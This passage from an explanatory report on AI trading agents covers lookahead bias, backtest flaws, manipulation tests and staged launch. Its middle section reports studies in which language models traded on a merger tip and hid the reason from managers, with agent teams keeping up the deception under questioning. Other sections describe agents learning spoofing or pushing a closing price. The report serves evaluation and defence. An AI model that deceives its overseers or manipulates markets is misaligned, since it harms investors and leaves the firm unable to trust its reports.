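Trading-R1's training data ran from January 2024 to May 2025. The researchers left out the three test months in the summer of 2024, but the model still trained on data from the months that followed. Its base model, Qwen3-4B, came out in 2025, so its earlier training data may also have covered that summer. A model trained on text reporting that a share soared can buy that share in a backtest without any skill at trading.

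*Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (Li, Wang and Ma, 2026) calls this parametric look-ahead bias. Wang measured it by asking GPT-5.6 Luna how stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. The model got the direction right 75 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for always guessing the more common direction. Its guesses correlated at 0.69 with the actual moves. For periods after its training data ended, the correlation fell to 0.25, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

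Hiding company names and dates reduces lookahead bias, but *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) warns that subtler cues remain. A more thorough remedy is to train models only on text written before a chosen date. In *DatedGPT* (2026), giving one such model access to future information raised its portfolio's average return from 0.283 to 0.330 per cent and its Sharpe ratio from 3.20 to 3.65. Lookahead bias therefore accounted for only a small part of the result.

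A model's memory of past prices does more damage when it affects the training reward as well as the test. If the model remembers the prices that determine its reward, training encourages it to recall them, which is useless in live trading because the prices are new. The report it writes during training may only justify an answer it already knew.

### Giving a general model an account

The simplest design gives an existing language model tools, a trading account and an instruction. Tests on live prices, or on prices from after the model's training data ended, can show how well this works.

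| Test | Period | Capital | Costs | Result | Holding the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, eight models | Four contests of two weeks | $10,000 per model in each contest | Not reported | About a third lost overall | Not reported |
| Nesler's agent | 30 days | $100,000, simulated | Not reported | About +7% | About +4.5% |
| Wang's test, six models | 2 January to 11 November 2026 | $100,000, simulated | 0.05% per trade, plus price impact and part of the overnight price change | −0.6% to +8.1%, average by model | +12.1% |

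The first two tests are too short to show much. In Alpha Arena, which the start-up Nof1 runs, only 6 of 32 results were profitable, but one of the contests required high leverage. Nesler's agent beat the market after he adjusted it to his taste, with drawdowns of up to 22 per cent. Bloomberg also cites a count of 11 such contests. Each had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two, so a single winner is weak evidence of skill.

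*When Agents Trade* (2025), by contrast, reports that agents traded profitably on live prices and often beat buying and holding. Its most consistent agent gained 8.6 per cent on Tesla, with a Sharpe ratio of 1.39, and 9.5 per cent on the drug company BioMarin, with a ratio of 1.96. The reported returns and volatilities imply that the test lasted only two or three months. An annualised Sharpe ratio has a standard error of more than 2 over so short a period, so these results could easily be luck.

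Wang's test is the most informative, with 91 runs over 2020, 2022 and 2026. For three of the six models, the training data ended before 2026. With company names hidden, Gemini 3.5 Flash gained 6.3 per cent in 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 7.2 per cent and Llama 3.2 3B lost 0.6 per cent. The agents held 57 per cent of their money in stocks on average. Putting that share in SPY would have earned about 7 per cent before interest on the cash, so most of their return can be explained without skill. No run in any year had a significant return beyond what its exposure to the market and to common investment styles would have earned. The agents did as well without headlines as with them.

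The six models handled risk no better. In the crash of 2020, they cut their stocks from 69 per cent of the account at the market's peak to 14 per cent at its low, and had returned to only 42 per cent by the end of June. None was a flagship model, so a stronger one might do better. But two runs of the same model that differed only by chance ended 5.2 points apart on average, so a designer would need many runs to prove that a stronger model was better.

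### Inside information under pressure

In 2023 Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research put GPT-4 in charge of a simulated firm's investments. The firm was under pressure to perform, and GPT-4 received a tip about an unannounced merger. It often traded on the tip and then hid the reason from its manager, although no instruction told it to lie. Changing the instructions substantially changed how often it did so. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues that the experiment doesn't prove an intent to deceive, because GPT-4 may have been continuing a story the researchers had set up. This is a fair objection to claims about the model's motives, but a trade like this would be a problem for a real firm whatever the motive.

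Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Collude*, repeated the test on seven open-weight models, all older than today's leading systems. They varied the pressure and the instructions, which ranged from ethical to ruthless. Single agents traded on the tip in 35.4 per cent of runs. Teams of three, which split the work of gathering information, recommending a trade and deciding, did so in 68.2 per cent. When the firm's survival was at stake, even teams given the ethical instructions traded on the tip and kept up the deception under questioning in 80 per cent of runs.

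Further training worked much better than those instructions, reducing the figure from 80 per cent to 3 per cent. The researchers first trained the models on general examples of honesty, none of which involved trading, and then trained them to match the word choices of a smaller honest model.

Newer models also become less honest under pressure. *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of them on paired tasks from 28 fields, including financial compliance. One version of each task was neutral, and the other added a pressure, a reward for success, a gap in supervision or a conflict between goals. On long tasks, the rate of deceptive behaviour rose from 1.5 to 47.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, from 58.3 to 83.3 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and from 3.1 to 99.6 per cent for Grok 4.5. These results show that good behaviour in a neutral test is a poor guide to behaviour under a demanding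 instruction. However, the tasks mostly concern false reports, so they don't measure how often the same models would trade on inside information.

### "Double this account by Friday, within the rules"

Suppose an owner gives an agent 10,000 on Monday morning and tells it to double the account in five trading days. That would require a gain of nearly 15 per cent a day. The share from earlier sections, held at the full Kelly fraction, would take about 15 years to double the account relative to cash.

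An agent that stakes the Kelly fraction of 10 per cent once a day on the favourable coin from the section on growth can't double its account in a five-day week. Even if it wins every time, 10,000 grows only to 16,105. If it stakes everything on Monday, it has a 55 per cent chance of doubling the account and a 45 per cent chance of losing it all. At fair odds and without borrowing, no strategy can have more than a 50 per cent chance of doubling the account, and trading costs lower that limit.

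Under the instruction, ending with 9,000 counts the same as ending with nothing. If the account is down to 6,000 on Thursday, the agent needs a gain of 233 per cent in the time left, and only an extreme bet could produce it.

"Within the rules" doesn't say what to do if no legal trade is likely to reach the target. The deadline also puts the agent under the kind of pressure that *DecepEval* uses to provoke deception, and a merger tip would be one of the easiest ways to succeed. A careful model would reply that the goal is unrealistic, but the owner shouldn't rely on that. A better instruction would be:

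- Grow this account over the next ten years. There is no target for any week or month, and holding cash is acceptable.
- Keep at most 60 per cent of the account in shares and at most 10 per cent in any one company. Do not borrow, sell short or trade options.
- If the account falls 15 per cent below its highest value, stop buying and tell me.
- Do not place orders you intend to cancel, and do not trade in order to move a price. If you learn something about a company that may not be public, do not trade its shares, and tell me.
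- Report every loss and every rejected order. Missing a gain is better than giving me an inaccurate report.

With 60 per cent in the example share, the account would outgrow cash by about 2.9 per cent a year. If all its shares fell by 30 per cent overnight, it would lose 18 per cent, so the owner has to be able to afford a loss of more than the 15 per cent at which buying stops. An order block outside the model should also enforce the numerical limits. Deciding whether information is public still takes judgement, so the owner should keep a record of everything the agent reads.

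### How far people use such agents

The retail broker Robinhood opened agentic trading in shares on 27 May 2026, and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase launched Coinbase for Agents on 11 June, according to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026). Bloomberg's *Robinhood Launches AI Stock Trading, Purchases on Credit Cards* (2026) reports that Robinhood customers connect an AI agent to a separate account, and the agent can use only the money deposited there. This sensibly limits the total loss, but it doesn't control how the agent trades. Robinhood says it doesn't supervise or audit the agents.

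Reliable figures on use are scarce. The American head of Moomoo, another broker, expects agents to account for about 20 per cent of its trading volume by the end of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *The AI shift turning everyday investors into mini quant funds*, though he has a product to promote. People can also build agents without a broker's tools. In CNA's *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That's terrifying*, a hydrologist with no trading experience describes building one that gets probabilities from a language model and sizes its bets with the Kelly criterion.

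On 23 June 2026, House Democrats led by Bill Foster and Brad Sherman sent the SEC 13 questions about these products. Foster and Sherman (2026) asked whether the SEC requires limits on funding, positions and order sizes, who is liable when an agent trades, and whether similar agents could move markets by reacting alike. They also asked about prompt injection and false information. They requested answers by 31 July, but the blog elmerdata.ai (2026), in *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, found no public reply by 13 August.

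In November, *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reported that professional traders expect the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships to protect their jobs for a while. Traders have an obvious interest in saying so, but Jay Azhang, whose company Nof1 runs Alpha Arena and is building a system for retail traders to create their own agents, also told Bloomberg in May that language models "can't really make money by themselves".

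## Testing the agent before and after launch

A trading agent can do well in a test because of skill, luck, market manipulation or an error in the simulator. This applies both to agents trained with a reward and to agents that follow written instructions. Testers should check the simulator first, because a fault there affects every later test.

### Replay or a market that reacts

The most common test replays recorded prices or orders and lets the agent trade against them, but the recorded traders can't respond to what it does. Suppose an agent buys ten equal lots, and each purchase raises the price by 0.10. In a replay, the recorded orders soon bring the price back, so every lot costs about as much as the first. In a real market, half of each increase would last, so the tenth lot would start 0.45 higher than the first, and the agent would pay 0.225 more per share on average than in the replay.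 Replay also hides spoofing, because the agent's decoy orders can't mislead the recorded traders.

*How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* (Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues, 2019) compared the two kinds of simulator by placing single large orders in each. In a replay of real orders, the price jumped and then drifted back towards its recorded path. In a simulated market with 100 simple traders who could react, the price settled at a new level. Each reactive simulation ran twice with the same random numbers, once with the large order and once without, so any difference in price came from the order. The comparison couldn't show which simulator was more realistic, because nobody can rerun a real market with an order removed.

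*Market Making with Scaled Beta Policies* (2022) defends testing on replayed market data when the agent's orders are too small to affect others much, and notes that simulators that react to the agent's orders are hard to calibrate. A badly calibrated simulator can reward strategies that work nowhere else. *Conditional Generators for Limit Order Book Environments* (Coletta, Jerome and colleagues, 2023) tested a neural network that generates the next order from the recent state of the market. The network raised prices when there were many buy orders, so a simple program could keep a buy order for 200 shares just below the best price, collect shares as the price rose, and sell everything at a profit at the end. A reinforcement learning agent that observed only its inventory and the spread found a similar strategy by itself.

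Before training the agent, a designer can run a few crude strategies in the simulator. If a program that quotes at fixed distances from the best prices makes a steady profit, as one did in this experiment, the simulator is too easy. Coletta and colleagues would rather a simulator be too hard than too easy.

It helps to run the finished agent in two kinds of simulator, one where the market reacts to its trades and one where it doesn't. Price impact usually costs an honest trader money, so an agent that earns more when the market reacts needs checking for manipulation.

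### Fixed costs and price impact

A flat rate of 0.1 per cent per trade ignores the size of the order. A common estimate of price impact is the square-root law:

price change = Y × σ × √(order size / average daily volume)

where σ is the daily volatility and Y is usually between 0.5 and 1. With Y = 1 and a volatility of 2 per cent, an order for 0.01 per cent of a day's volume moves the price by 0.02 per cent, and an order for 10 per cent moves it by 0.63 per cent. A flat rate overcharges the small order and undercharges the large one, so it gives the agent no reason to trade in smaller amounts.

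In March 2026, *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments* compared a flat trading cost rate with the Almgren–Chriss model, in which the cost per share rises with the order's share of daily volume. It used five algorithms on NASDAQ 100 stocks: PPO, SAC, DDPG, TD3 (a refinement of DDPG) and A2C (a simpler relative of PPO). The table gives the agents' returns in the final test. The margin agents, which could borrow and sell short, kept their original settings, while the others used tuned settings.

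| Task and algorithm | Flat 0.1% | Impact model |
|---|---|---|
| Stock trading, PPO | 34% | 25% |
| Stock trading, TD3 | 24% | 30% |
| Portfolio weights, PPO | 31% | 28% |
| Portfolio weights, TD3 | 26% | 32% |
| Portfolio weights, A2C | about 30% | about 30% |
| Portfolio weights, SAC | 30% | 29% |
| Portfolio weights, DDPG | 28% | 27% |
| Margin trading, PPO | 15% | 9% |
| Margin trading, A2C | 5.5% | 6.4% |

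An equally weighted NASDAQ 100 fund returned 19 per cent. In margin trading, DDPG's Sharpe ratio rose from −2.1 to 0.3 under the impact model, while SAC's fell from −0.5 to −1.2.

The changes in ranking are weak evidence, because the test covered little more than a year and the study doesn't report repeated training runs. The effect on trading behaviour is more convincing. Without tuning, the TD3 stock trader replaced 19 per cent of its portfolio a day under the flat rate and paid about $200,000 a day in costs. Under the impact model, it replaced 1 per cent and paid $8,000, and its return fell only from 22 to 18 per cent.

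Some agents also placed larger orders the longer they trained. An untuned PPO agent's average order grew from 1 to 2.4 per cent of daily volume on the training data, even with impact costs. A designer should therefore track order size as well as profit during training. It would also help to know what the flat-rate agents would have earned with impact costs, but the study didn't backtest them that way.

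### Profits that exist only in the accounts

Balch and colleagues point out that simple backtests fill orders at the mid-price or the last traded price, though a real buyer has to pay what sellers ask. If the spread is 0.10, filling at the mid-price overstates profit by 0.05 per share. An agent that trades 10,000 shares a day is then credited with 500 a day in false profit, and the reward encourages it to trade more.

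A simulator can make a similar error with limit orders. Many orders may be waiting at the same price, and the agent's order normally joins the back of the queue. If the simulator fills that order as soon as the price touches its limit, it gives the agent trades it would often have missed. In reality, a buy order at the back is most likely to fill when sellers keep coming, which is also when the price is likely to drop further.

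Stale prices also create false profits in a simulator. Suppose a rarely traded share last sold for 100 in the morning, and bad news then lowers its value to 98. If the simulator still lets the agent sell at 100, the agent earns 2 per share even though no real buyer would pay 100, so it learns to sell short any share that hasn't traded since the news.

The gain of 40 in the report's first trading example came from a third error, valuing shares at a price the agent had just pushed up. It is safer to value holdings at what the agent would receive by selling them into the order book. The test should also end with the agent actually selling everything, so that the final profit is in cash.

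Delaying every order by one step is an easy way to check for such errors. A strategy that holds shares for weeks should lose little from a delay of a minute, but profits from stale prices may disappear. The designer can also repeat the test in a second simulator written by someone else. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) warns that the same strategy can have materially different Sharpe ratios in different programs.

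### The best of 1,000 worthless strategies

If a team tests 1,000 strategies whose true Sharpe ratio is zero on one year of data, some will look good by chance, because an annual Sharpe ratio measured over one year has a standard error of about 1. If the trials are independent, the best will have a Sharpe ratio of about 3.2 on average. Five algorithms, 20 penalty weights and ten random seeds (the starting numbers for the random choices in training) already make 1,000 trials.

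Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, proposed a correction. It starts with the Sharpe ratio that the best of N worthless strategies would reach on average:

threshold = √V × [0.423 z(1 − 1/N) + 0.577 z(1 − 1/(eN))]

V is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across the trials, e is 2.718, and z(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For 1,000 trials and V = 1, the z values are 3.09 and 3.38, and the threshold is 3.26, close to the exact figure of 3.24. The deflated Sharpe ratio is then

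Φ[(S − threshold) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − skewness × S + (kurtosis − 1)/4 × S²)]

Here S is the strategy's Sharpe ratio, measured per period like the threshold, T is the number of periods, and Φ converts the result into a probability. Skewness is negative when the largest losses are more extreme than the largest gains, and kurtosis is high when extreme returns are common. Negative skewness and high kurtosis make a good record less convincing. A result of 0.95 means that a strategy whose true ratio equalled the threshold would produce a ratio below S 95 per cent of the time.

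Gencay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, had GPT-4.1 write 100 strategies for American shares and recorded every trial. The best strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69 on data from 2017 to 2021. The Sharpe ratio threshold, adjusted for 102 trials, was 1.21, and the strategy's deflated Sharpe ratio was 0.86, below the usual cutoff of 0.95. On data from 2022 to 2025, which the search had not used, its Sharpe ratio fell to 0.18. The strategy gained 4.7 per cent over those four years, while holding the shares gained 40.8 per cent.

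Short records raise the Sharpe ratio threshold sharply. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) calculated a daily threshold of 0.26, or about 4.1 annualized, for 545 trials on 139 days of data. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues advise against trying more than 45 variations of a strategy on five years of daily data, because the best of 45 worthless variations would have an annual Sharpe ratio of about 1.

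The formula treats the trials as independent, but versions of one agent usually resemble each other. The threshold is then too high, as *VST* (2026) acknowledges for its search through 852 portfolios. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) instead uses an estimate of the effective number of independent trials. This is reasonable, but a team could improve a disappointing result by changing how it makes the estimate, so it should choose the method before the test.

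Deflating the Sharpe ratio can't reveal that a strategy uses future data. Gencay deliberately gave one strategy the next day's returns. Its Sharpe ratio was 34.7 on the original data and 51.5 on the later data, and its deflated Sharpe ratio was 1.00. Reviewers who see Sharpe ratios that high should check for leaked data before crediting the strategy with skill.

### Held-back data and repeated training

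The designer should reserve the most recent part of the data and use it only once, to test the agent after choosing it. If the designer changes the agent because of the result, that data has influenced the design, so the next version needs new test data.

Even held-back data are seldom enough to establish whether an agent has skill. Gencay calculates that a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 needs about eleven years of new data to reach ordinary statistical significance. A profit on held-back data isn't proof of skill, since a portfolio with random weights earned 23 per cent in one of his nine-year tests.

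The random seed alone can change an agent's test results. *AI Trading's Alpha Singularity* (2026) trained a PPO-based method for finding trading signals with identical settings but different seeds. On the same held-back data, one run had a Sharpe ratio of 1.33 and another had −3.06. Three runs may be too few to reveal this variation. In *CRAX* (2026), a set of simulated control tasks, the first three runs sometimes gave similar results by chance, and the next 17 gave different ones.

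*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2021 study of Atari games in which comparisons based on five runs per task found false improvements more than half the time. That study recommended the interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the runs before averaging. This works well for comparing algorithms, but an agent's owner also needs to see the excluded runs, because the worst quarter may include a run in which the agent lost all the money in the account.

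### A test for manipulation

To test whether an agent profits from manipulation, the designer can remove the conditions the manipulation depends on and measure the remaining profit. Before running this test, the designer should put a hand-written spoofing program into the simulator, as Byrd did, and check that it makes money. If it doesn't, the other traders probably ignore the order book, and passing the test in that simulator doesn't show that the agent avoids manipulation.

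The next step is to rerun the trained agent under three changes, with learning turned off. Each rerun should use the same random numbers as the original run and cover many simulated days.

| Change | What a large drop in profit suggests | Innocent explanation | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can't cancel orders | It depends on withdrawing orders | A market maker is stuck with outdated prices | Decoys that expire by themselves |
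| Other traders don't react to the agent | It profits from influencing them | Its quotes attracted genuine trades | Influence on kinds of trader missing from the simulator |
| Linked positions don't count | Its trades lose money by themselves | The trades were a genuine hedge | Manipulation within one market |

For the second change, the designer can use the test described earlier, which hides the agent's waiting orders but still lets them fill. The designer can also vary how strongly the other traders react. In Byrd's market, traders reacted less to smaller decoys, and the spoofing program earned less. If an agent's profit rises steadily with the strength of the reaction, the profit is more likely to come from influencing other traders than from chance.

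For linked positions, another simulation run can distinguish a hedge from an attempt to move the closing price. The designer simulates the same day without the agent and settles the linked contract at that run's closing price. A genuine hedge works almost as well at this price because it does not depend on the agent's effect on the market. An agent that was pushing the closing price loses its gain on the contract but still bears the cost of the trades it used to move the price.

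Profit may also fall just because the agent is in an unfamiliar market. Retraining it under the changed rules helps check for this. If the new version earns nearly as much, the designer has found an honest alternative, though the original agent may still have manipulated the market.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines intention in a way that suggests another check. Roughly, an agent intentionally causes an outcome if a different policy would have served it just as well if the outcome had been guaranteed. A designer can make the simulated price rise whether or not the agent places a large buy order, and retrain the agent. If it stops placing the orders, it was probably using them to raise the price. This is evidence about the policy, but it doesn't establish what anyone at the firm intended.

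### Crashes missing from the data

A stress test shows what the agent would lose in an event its data don't contain. Useful cases include an overnight fall of 30 per cent, a spread ten times its normal width, an hour without buyers and a price feed that freezes while trading continues. The designer should keep some cases out of training, because the agent may learn to handle only the ones it was trained on.

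Slow crashes need their own test because an overnight crash test would miss an agent's habit of buying as the price falls, which is typical of the rare-crash strategies discussed earlier. An agent with 10 per cent of its account in a share loses 4 per cent of the account if the price falls by 40 per cent overnight. If the price instead falls by the same amount in ten steps of 5 per cent, and the agent buys more shares worth a tenth of its original account after each of the first nine steps, it loses about 24 per cent of that account.

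Stress tests don't show how likely a crash is. The owner still has to decide which losses would be unacceptable even if they were very unlikely.

### Launching in stages

In the first live stage, the agent should receive live prices and record the orders it would have placed, without sending them. This reveals late data and software faults. Like a replay, it can't show how other traders would react to the agent's orders.

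The agent can then trade at perhaps 1 or 2 per cent of its planned size, mainly to measure costs, which takes much less time than measuring skill. If the cost of an order typically varies by 0.1 percentage points around its average, 400 orders are enough to estimate the average with a standard error of 0.005 points. Costs at this size will understate costs at full size, because under the square-root law an order 100 times as large moves the price ten times as far. The firm should therefore increase the size in steps and compare the measured impact with the prediction at each step.

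The firm should write its stopping rules before launch, when nobody has a profit to protect. The numbers here are only examples.

| What to monitor | When to stop |
|---|---|
| Cost per trade | Twice the predicted cost over 200 orders |
| Account value, calculated by a separate program | Any difference that nobody can explain |
| Drawdown | Three quarters of the owner's limit |
| Large waiting orders | Almost none fill, while small orders on the other side usually do |
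| Trading near the close | More than 5% of the market's volume while a linked contract is open |
| Market data | Values far outside the range in training |

The kill switch should act on these rules automatically, and a person should decide whether to restart. One quarter's returns are too noisy to be much of a reason, by themselves, for stopping the agent or ignoring an alert. An agent with a true annual Sharpe ratio of 1 has about a 31 per cent chance of losing money in any given quarter.

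Retraining produces a new policy, so the old test results no longer apply. Live data also include other traders' responses to the agent's own orders, which replayed data do not. An agent that had no way to learn manipulation before launch can learn it from those responses. The firm should therefore repeat all the tests, including the one for manipulation, after each retraining. It should also add every new version to the count of trials, which grows by 1,040 a year if the firm trains twenty candidates a week.

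Records have to identify which version of the agent produced each result. *OOM-RL II* (2026) examines a trading system that software agents kept changing, and describes how those changes and incomplete records limit what its results can explain. A firm that saves the policy, code and training data for each version can at least rerun the version that caused a problem.

### A worked review

Heron is a fictional agent with an account of 10 million. It makes a market in one share. The firm also has contracts with clients that gain value for the firm if the share closes higher. The owner will accept a drawdown of at most 10 per cent. The team proposes this reward for each minute, with γ = 0.99 and one episode per trading day:

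reward = ln(V_new/V_old) − 0.1 × increase in drawdown

V includes cash, the contracts, and shares valued at the mid-price. The reviewer asks for changes before any testing. V should value shares at what Heron could sell them for. The episode should continue until Heron has sold its shares the next morning. If it ends at the close, V includes any price rise Heron has caused but not the later fall. With 390 minutes in the day, a discount factor of γ = 0.99 gives a reward at the end only 2 per cent of the weight of one at the start, so γ should be 1. The drawdown penalty can't enforce the owner's limit, so a position cap outside the agent is needed.

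The team makes these changes and trains 200 versions, using 40 settings with five seeds each. In a replay of three years of orders, the best version has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.9. If the standard error of each ratio is 1/√3, the threshold for 200 trials is 1.60 and the deflated ratio is about 0.70. The other four versions with the same settings have ratios of 1.2, 0.9, 0.7 and −0.4. On a held-back year, the best version has a ratio of 0.8, with a standard error of about 1. Heron may be profitable, but the evidence is weak.

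The agent earns 2,200 a day in the replay of historical data and 4,000 in a simulator where other traders react to its orders. Its profit should be lower in the simulator, where its own orders move prices against it. A hand-written spoofing program also makes money in this simulator, so the agent's extra profit could come from manipulation, and the reviewer runs the manipulation test next.

| Run | Heron's average daily profit |
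|---|---|
| Normal | 4,000 |
| No cancelling | 2,900 |
| Waiting orders hidden from other traders | 3,900 |
| Client contracts left out | 900 |
| Contracts settled at the close from a run without Heron | 1,200 |

Heron's profit drops when it can't cancel orders, probably because it needs to cancel when prices change. Spoofing is a less likely explanation, since hiding Heron's orders costs it only 100. The problem is the contracts, which bring in 3,100 a day but only 300 when Heron can't affect the settlement price. The other 2,800 comes from pushing up the close, and order records confirm that Heron buys heavily in the last ten minutes.

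The reviewer rejects this version. The team retrains Heron with a reward that settles the contracts at the closing price from a matching run without Heron. The new version earns 2,600 a day in the reactive simulator and no longer trades unusually heavily near the close.

The stress test reveals another fault. The position cap is 3 million, so an overnight fall of 30 per cent would cost 900,000, or 9 per cent of the account at its peak. That is acceptable at the peak, but if Heron were already 4 per cent below it, the drawdown would reach 13 per cent. The reviewer replaces the fixed cap with the further loss allowed by the owner's limit, divided by 0.3. At 4 per cent below the peak, this allows a position of 2 million.

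The team has already used its held-back year, so only new data can provide a fresh test. The reviewer approves Heron for three months at 2 per cent of its planned size, with a block on purchases in the last ten minutes while client contracts are open. Three months is long enough to compare Heron's costs with the simulator's, but not to confirm that it makes money. If costs match the prediction and no stopping rule triggers, the firm may increase Heron's size fourfold and review it again. If the team retrains Heron on the live data, the new version has to pass the whole review before it trades.
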